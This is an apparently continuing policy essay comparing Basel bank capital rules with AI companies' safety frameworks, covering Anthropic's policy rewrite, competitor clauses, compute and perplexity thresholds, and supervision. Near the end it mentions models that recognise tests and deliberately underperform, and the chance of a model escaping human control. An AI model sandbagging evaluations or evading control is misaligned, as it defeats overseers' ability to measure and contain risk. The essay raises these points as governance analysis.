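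However, the simulation assumed an honest bank, so underestimates like those in the German loan study would add to these errors. It also ignored the ways banks exploit fixed weights, so it makes the simple rules look better than they are as well.

### Who sets the numbers, and how complicated the rules are

Haldane and Madouros wanted changes well beyond the choice of capital ratio:

- Regulators should remove internal models from the capital rules and set weights themselves for broad classes of assets. Floors under the models' results would help, but would leave the complicated machinery in place.
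- The leverage ratio should come first, or at least have equal standing with the risk-weighted ratio. Basel III's minimum of 3% was too low. The largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, and a threshold of about 4% would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms.
- Supervision should rely on fewer, much more experienced people, who would use their judgement and work from a shorter rulebook.
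- Banks should pay an explicit charge for complexity, and governments should consider limits on banks' size and the separation of commercial from investment banking.

These proposals address two different complaints about Basel II, that banks supplied the risk numbers and that the rules were very complicated. The two are easy to confuse because both applied to IRB. But regulators could ban every internal model and still have complicated rules, if they replaced the models with a thousand pages of fixed weights. Haldane and Madouros objected to that kind of rulebook as well, and gave the example of the Volcker rule, an American ban on banks trading for their own profit, whose consultation document ran to 298 pages.

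A firm can also set its own simple limits. A short AI safety framework with a few thresholds described in words avoids estimating millions of parameters, but the company still decides where the thresholds lie. The research on overfitting doesn't justify trusting that decision, and the evidence from bank loans gives some reason to doubt it.

They admit a weakness in their preference for experienced supervisors. Good judgement comes from experience, and few supervisors work through even one full crisis cycle. The rarity of crises makes the models unreliable, but it also makes it hard to train the people who would replace those models.

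### How simple rules fail

A leverage ratio requires the same capital for each dollar of assets, however risky, so it gives banks an even stronger reason to hold risky assets than Basel I's broad risk classes did.

Take a bank with €100 million of assets and an average risk weight of 25%. Leaving aside differences in what counts as capital, the 8% risk-weighted requirement comes to €2 million and a 3% leverage ratio to €3 million. The bank can swap safe assets for riskier ones without needing more capital until its average risk weight reaches 37.5%, when the risk-weighted requirement also reaches €3 million. With only a leverage ratio, it could keep making such swaps indefinitely without needing more capital. Haldane and Madouros acknowledged this danger, which is why they suggested giving the two ratios equal standing.

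A leverage ratio can make banks more stable even if it leads them to take more risk. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) models banks for which the leverage ratio is the tighter requirement. In the model, these banks take more risk, but their higher capital more than offsets it, making them more stable. Data on a large sample of EU banks supported both predictions.

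Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a problem that neither ratio measured. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term US government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These almost never default, so regulators gave them low or zero risk weights. But they lost a lot of value when interest rates rose in 2022, and the following March depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had comfortably met both its risk-weighted and leverage requirements, because the weights covered default risk and its capital figures left out the fall in bond prices. Its ratio of loans to deposits, one of the better predictors of failure in the 2006 data, also looked safe, since the bank had lent out less than half of its deposits.

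A simple rule thus depends heavily on regulators picking the right thing to measure. To address this, American regulators have since proposed that large regional banks count most unrealised gains and losses on securities in their capital (Federal Register, 2026). The change would cover bonds a bank classes as available for sale, but not those it intends to hold to maturity, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's holdings.

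### What regulators adopted

Basel III kept internal models and added simpler limits alongside them. The 2010 version introduced the 3% leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-weighted ratio, whereas Haldane and Madouros preferred the reverse order. In 2017 the Basel Committee restricted the models themselves. Banks could no longer use their own estimates of loss given default for large companies or other banks, or model operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and system failures.

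The 2017 package also introduced the output floor, which sets a bank's risk-weighted assets at the higher of its modelled total and 72.5% of the standardised total. If a bank's models give €50 billion and the standardised approach gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, its capital requirement rises from €4 billion to €5.8 billion.

The floor weakens the incentive to underestimate risk without removing it. Suppose all of a bank's loans are like the earlier loan to a large unrated company, with a standardised weight of 100%. Under the present rules, cutting the estimated PD from 1% to 0.5% would lower the modelled weight from 82.06% to 61.88%. With the floor, the bank's weight could fall only to 72.5%, so the bank would lose just over half of the benefit. Cutting the PD further would not lower the weight. But a bank at the floor has a new reason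 to hold the riskiest loans in each standardised class, as banks did under Basel I.

The EU's version took effect in January 2025 and raises the floor in steps from 50% to 72.5% in 2030. But until the end of 2032, EU banks can use a weight of 65% instead of 100% in the floor calculation for unrated companies whose probability of default is 0.5% or less. The bank estimates that probability itself, so its own model can lower the floor meant to constrain it. The UK's rules are due to start in January 2027, with the full floor in 2030. In December 2025 the European Central Bank proposed merging the EU's capital buffers into two, which would simplify the rules without changing who estimates the risks.

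The United States is going further in restricting internal models. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest American banks have had to meet the standardised requirement even when their models give a lower figure, in effect a floor of 100%. On 19 March 2026, regulators proposed to replace the two parallel calculations with one "expanded risk-based approach" for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The proposal would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks could still use models for trading risk, without an output floor, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*.

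The plan would largely deliver Haldane and Madouros's first remedy, but not the short rulebook they wanted. The FDIC (2026), one of the regulators behind it, says a single calculation would simplify the framework, but also describes "more granular, risk-sensitive treatments" and several new categories of credit exposure. Smaller banks could opt in, and Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026) warns that some would face more complexity in exchange for lower requirements.

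Stopping banks from measuring their own risk also does not guarantee that they will hold more capital. The 2023 version of the American plan would have raised requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16% (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). After a backlash from the industry, the March 2026 version would lower them by about 5%, according to a Chinese news report (CFi.CN, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finalise the rules shortly. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, gives 10 December as the date of the Board's vote.

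## Does the banking lesson carry over to AI safety frameworks, and which kind of regulation does it favour?

An AI company that tests its own models has much the same conflict of interest as a bank that estimates its own PDs. Mehta matches six parts of Basel III with AI equivalents but doesn't take IRB apart. Doing so gives roughly this:

| Part of IRB | Closest AI equivalent | Who decides in banking | Who decides in AI |
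|---|---|---|---|
| PD estimate | Capability evaluation | The bank, using an approved model | The company |
| Risk weight | Safeguards required at a capability threshold | Regulators, through their formula | Mostly the company |
| Cost of extra capital | Expense of safeguards and delay | Follows from the regulators' formula | Follows mostly from the company's own policy |
| Approval of the bank's model | Outside review | The supervisor | Usually the company |

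Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with a model. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves these after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management.

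Anthropic must get outside review of a risk assessment only if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

This much discretion does not prove that AI companies game their frameworks, and no AI study has evidence comparable to the German records that pair banks' estimated default probabilities with actual defaults. Outsiders can, however, examine how companies have used their freedom to change the rules.

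### Anthropic rewrites its thresholds

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment. Some of the tougher safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

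Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models tend to appear before such studies finish.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
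- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. Anthropic says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the point of the policy.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, report another reason, which is closer to the banking problem. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. The rewrite reduces that incentive by making the consequences of such a declaration much lighter. The German loan data somewhat support this approach, since the PDs that did not affect capital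 were more accurate. But those PDs also didn't make any bank hold more capital, and a candid report that a model is dangerous won't protect anyone unless somebody acts on it.

It can be hard to tell gaming from learning, as the threshold for automating AI research shows. Under the old policy, a model crossed the first such threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

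Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The threshold is now met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes do not count.

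Anthropic dropped the threshold just as it became hard to rule out that its models had crossed it, which could look suspicious. But it had already promised to report on sabotage risks from its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as its decision. In May 2025 it had also introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model required them, which a company interested only in low risk measurements would be unlikely to do.

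Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

### Relaxing safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones

Anthropic mainly argued for the rewrite on the grounds that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A similar worry lies behind clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), also for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, some only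 by implication. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's version lets the company lower its safeguards only after confirming that another developer has a model with a "High" or "Critical" capability and lacks comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

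This makes some sense, because safeguards are expensive and may achieve little if a terrorist can get the same help from another model. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge when this is true. A company would have to assess a rival's model and safeguards from outside, and Anthropic was unsure even about its own Claude Opus 4. The argument also holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using the two together.

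The argument is even weaker for accidents. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

Williams and colleagues also warn that such clauses let the least responsible company set the baseline for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay above the other developer slows the decline in standards but does not set a fixed minimum. But under bank capital rules, a bank can't hold less capital because another bank is reckless, since the IRB formula has no input for a rival's capital.

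Anthropic has since replaced its clause with stricter conditions. If a comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

The Basel accords set a more encouraging precedent here by giving competing banks in many countries a common minimum. Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, suggested in January 2024 that AI regulation could learn from this cooperation (Prakash, 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). He was talking about international coordination, not banks' internal models, so his view is compatible with the evidence that banks underestimated their risks. A common minimum for AI would remove much of the reason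 for competitor clauses, whether companies or regulators measured the risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Mehta calls the parallel with Basel "exact" for gaming, because AI companies would have the same reason as banks to choose favourable assumptions. He is writing about risk scores he proposes himself, not the tests companies run today. He describes the wider analogy as structural rather than literal, and the differences he lists don't all support the same conclusion.

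Researchers could compare banks' risk estimates with loan defaults, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to compare with an AI company's risk assessments. Bias in those assessments could therefore go unnoticed for longer. Regulators would have the same trouble setting fixed thresholds, so the lack of data is not a reason to give them the job. AI does have one advantage over bank lending, because an outsider with enough access can often repeat a capability test soon after the company runs it. This shows what the model can do, though not how likely it is to cause harm.

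AI companies also have no equivalent of a balance sheet that auditors could use to check a model's capabilities. This makes it harder to find a simple measure like the leverage ratio, which relies on audited figures for total assets. Lenders and trading partners don't continually reprice an AI company's safety risk either, so researchers have no obvious equivalent of the interest rates that cast doubt on the German banks' PDs.

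AI capabilities change over weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. An AI model would be obsolete before a process as slow as IRB approval had finished. This counts against detailed rules and slow approvals, and is the best argument for leaving companies some discretion. The lack of a lender of last resort, however, is a reason for more caution. A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread, so underestimating the risk could do far more harm than in banking.

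Mehta also cites research showing that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A company could then underestimate a model's capabilities without any bias of its own. Independent testing alone would not fix this, because a government laboratory running the same test might get the same wrong result.

Finally, AI companies advertise what their models can do, while banks have little reason to advertise risky loans. Williams and colleagues note that companies' public statements may exaggerate performance. This incentive to advertise may offset some of the pressure to measure risk as low, although a company can boast about a model's general ability and still report little danger.

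### Rules and crude measures

The bank evidence is a good reason not to let a company's own risk assessment alone determine its safeguards. It is a weaker guide to what should replace that arrangement. One option is prescriptive rules, under which a regulator would specify the tests, how to run them and which safeguards the results require. Companies would have less room to choose favourable assumptions, and regulators could enforce the rules more easily.

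But Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that detailed rules can quickly become outdated or turn into box-ticking. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for a sixfold buffer between the models the company tested and a dangerous threshold. About a year later, Anthropic dropped the figure because its methods couldn't measure such a buffer reliably. A company isn't neutral when it judges its own rule, but a regulator would have faced the same measurement problem.

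Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe and secure, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, regulators and third parties would closely monitor companies' compliance, and governments would urgently build expertise. Their case depends partly on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The German supervisors' record with IRB casts some doubt on that assumption. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

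Regulators could instead use a crude measure such as a compute threshold, which would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever its developer thought of the danger. Like a leverage ratio, it would ignore differences in risk between models trained with the same amount. But the company would have no capability estimate to bias, and the model couldn't affect the result by recognising a test.

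Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. If training became twice as efficient every year, a model that needs eight units of compute today would need only one in three years. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once covered. Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered but would also bring more small developers under the rules.

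In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone, because it reflects gains in efficiency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

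Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. According to the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), each company measures prediction on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. The scores also leave out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same prediction score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

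Kaplan expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Banks responded similarly to Basel I by moving towards risks that its risk weights did not capture. Measuring perplexity on a common text would make the scores comparable, but companies would still have an incentive to use more reinforcement learning.

### Supervisors and a minimum set of safeguards

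Supervision relies less on finding the right measure in advance. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes prohibiting companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about models a company uses internally but has not released. The compute threshold would determine only which companies are supervised, so it would not have to measure danger precisely.

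Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially when companies can pay far higher salaries. The banking record gives reason to worry about routine approval, but closer inspections, such as the one at JPMorgan, found serious problems. Leitner and Yilmaz's theory suggests that a company required to hand over every result may avoid running the most revealing tests. Supervisors could order those tests themselves if they knew which ones the company had avoided.

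Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a system close to supervision in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that large companies are shaping rules to suit themselves. Mehta agrees that heavy compliance costs can protect large companies from smaller rivals.

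The value of outside testing also depends on how much access the testers have. Mehta proposes counting an hour of testing in full if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as a fifth of an hour if the tester can use only the public interface. The weights are illustrative, but they show how a long list of outside tests could exaggerate how thoroughly anyone had checked a model.

To address gaming, Mehta borrows from the output floor. He would score the damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it can act and one for how many users and systems it reaches. The company would calculate this score, and evaluators would calculate a standardised version from fixed tables. Both would be disclosed, and auditors could penalise serious misreporting.

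A company might rate a model with 100 units of training compute at 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, for a score of 6. The standard tables give 0.8 and 0.5, for a score of 40. If regulators borrowed Basel's 72.5% floor, the company would have to use a score of at least 29 when working out its safeguards. Mehta does not suggest a percentage, and one would make little sense for capability tests, which lead to a set of safeguards rather than an amount of capital. But regulators could apply the same idea by requiring a minimum set of safeguards.

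Suppose a company concludes that its new model gives novices little help with biological weapons, so its own framework allows release with ordinary safeguards. A public body then runs the same test it uses for every developer and rates the risk as high. The company must now protect the model's weights against theft and block dangerous biology requests, even if it disagrees with the rating. It can publish its reasons for disagreeing alongside the two ratings. If its own rating had required stronger safeguards than the minimum set by the public rating, it would have had to apply those as well.

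This option fits the banking evidence better than the others because it limits what a company gains by rating its own risk as low, without requiring anyone to prove bias. It would work only if the standard rating did not depend on the company's own ratings. The EU made the mistake of letting banks' own estimates of default probability reduce the output floor.

A good standard test is hard to find. Basel had used fixed weights for almost 30 years before it adopted the output floor, and AI regulators have no equivalent measure. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that a quick test might rate almost every advanced model as high risk, while a laboratory trial might finish too late to be useful. Companies could also train their models to do badly on a known test. Regulators would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often, which would require the expert staff that Wills wants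 supervisors to recruit.
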